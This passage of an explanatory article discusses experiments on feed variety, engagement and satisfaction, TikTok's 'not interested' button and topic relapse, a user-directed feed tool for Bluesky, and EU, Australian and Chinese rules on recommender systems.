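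Ratings depend on more than the mix of topics. In the same study, online participants' average engagement rating fell from 5.26 to 4.79 when the researchers secretly hid a random 30% of the videos. Hiding 5% made no significant difference. Random removal leaves the mix of topics about the same on average, so the fall probably has another cause. Masood and colleagues suggest that TikTok spaces similar videos apart and that removing videos disrupted this spacing.

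*More of the Same?*, a 2025 news experiment by Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, assigned people to different feeds. It asked 200 people to save at least five articles that interested them, then invited them back 48 hours later, and 166 returned. In one group's feed, 70% of the articles resembled the ones they had saved, compared with 30% in the other group's feed.

| | Mostly similar articles | Mostly dissimilar articles |
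|---|---|---|
| Share that felt familiar | 71% | 36% |
| Satisfaction with chosen articles (out of 5) | 4.15 | 4.34 |
| Perceived diversity (out of 5) | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| Clicks, first visit | 5.85 | 5.75 |
| Clicks, second visit | 5.51 | 4.06 |

Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Clicks fell more among people with dissimilar feeds. This difference was reported as not significant, but its p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The overall fall in clicks is harder to interpret because people had to save five articles on the first visit, which may have raised the number they clicked on.

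The satisfaction questions covered the articles people had chosen, not the whole feed, so someone who found one excellent article among thirty dull ones could still give a high score.

Neither study directly tests variety. Both compare what people saw with what they had seen or chosen before. An evening of nothing but volcano videos would be a complete change for most people, but it would still be narrow. Conversely, a reader who saved articles on eight subjects could get a "similar" feed that covers all eight, which may be why the two groups found their feeds equally diverse.

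### Do watch time and satisfaction agree?

The results hint that holding people's attention doesn't necessarily satisfy them. Familiar material held attention better in the video and news experiments, but it didn't make the news readers any more satisfied. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less with them. The companies have an interest in making this argument. Hutchinson also points out that people who engage less may still be better off, since they might be glad to spend less time scrolling.

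A platform that judges added variety only by watch time could therefore reject changes that its users would like. But these studies don't establish that users would like them. The video experiment measured watch time but not satisfaction, and the TikTok result may come from how many videos people watched. A better experiment would vary only the range of topics, then ask people straight afterwards and again the next day whether they had spent their time well.

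There is even less evidence on whether the effects last. Kasangu and colleagues report that people's interest in 12 news topics didn't change over the 48 hours. But people answered the second set of questions before they saw the similar or dissimilar feed, so this result can't show how either feed affected their interests. The Spotify podcast experiment followed people for much longer, and the effects of personalised suggestions shrank quickly once the suggestions stopped.

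### What can users change?

Users can reduce an unwanted topic on TikTok, but it may come back. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with their duplicate accounts. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "not interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts with no interest in cooking.

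The main experiment covered three topics, with five runs each. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic for another 200 videos. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
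|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is bad depends on the person. Someone who was tired of cooking videos last week and watches them again today probably wants them back. A gambler who is trying to quit and gives in one evening probably doesn't want more betting videos the next day. The algorithm gets the same signal from both. A button that blocked a topic for a month, whatever the user watched in the meantime, would suit the gambler better.

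The experiment also makes the button look easier to use than it is. TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so some people may not know it exists. The test accounts pressed it for every matching video, which few people would have the patience to do. Each phase lasted only 200 videos, less than a typical donor watched in a day, so the results don't show whether the topic stays out of the feed for weeks.

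*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. Researchers at Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL built it for the social network Bluesky. The user chooses the sources, writes instructions about what to include or leave out, and sets the ranking priorities. A person could ask for less politics on weekdays, or for one post in five to be about something new to her.

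Such a feed follows what people say they want instead of guessing from what they watch, which would help the gambler. But it won't necessarily be broader. Someone can ask for only bread-making, and the feed will follow that request until she changes it, even if she has lost interest in bread.

### What do the rules require?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services, including their recommender systems, at least once a year (Article 34) and to take effective measures against those risks (Article 35). Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. A version without personalisation can't create a filter bubble, but it can still show a narrow range of content.

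On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaches this law (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission objects to a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of video brings more of the same. It is particularly concerned about repeated videos on sadness, isolation and body image, and about their effect on minors and vulnerable adults. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok can respond to the evidence. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

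In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok says that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" may harm people even if each video complies with the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. TikTok cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. Isola objects that these removals can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that break no rules.

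This objection is right, and the period matters for the remedy too. Dispersion could spread 40 dieting videos over a week instead of one evening. That might help if the harm comes from seeing them close together, but not if it comes from the total number. Regulators would therefore need both figures, such as how many sensitive videos appear in any 50 a user sees and how many she sees in a month. The law doesn't set a period for either. The Commission's concern about sequences of similar videos fits a single session best, although repeated exposure could also mean the same theme every evening for months.

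An earlier preliminary finding, from February 2026, was that features such as infinite scroll push users into "autopilot mode". This concerns how long people watch more than how varied their feeds are. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

Australia has chosen to let users switch personalisation off. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users over 16 and ask whether their default feed should include personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators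 they follow, although some reports describe the plan as a move to chronological feeds by default. Most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The duties take effect after 12 months, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

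The Australian choice applies every time a user opens the app, so it could affect what she sees over months, but it may not broaden her feed. Someone who follows mostly dieting accounts could end up with a more concentrated feed, and she would lose the recommendations that might have introduced her to something else. The experiment on X also suggests that an algorithm can keep affecting people after they switch it off, through the accounts it led them to follow. The Act deals with faster harms separately. It requires platforms to strengthen protections for under-18s against content about suicide and eating disorders, according to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

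China has gone furthest in making variety a goal. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies began a campaign of several months against a list of problems with algorithms, the first of which was "information cocoons". They told platforms to stop pushing very similar content that gets users hooked, and to make recommendations more varied.

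The campaign's instructions didn't define variety or say over what period platforms should measure it. An app could make each session more varied by mixing in a few unrelated videos, which would annoy someone who wanted an evening of cooking videos. It could also make each month more varied by changing a user's main topic every week, but that wouldn't help a teenager whose topic this week is dieting.
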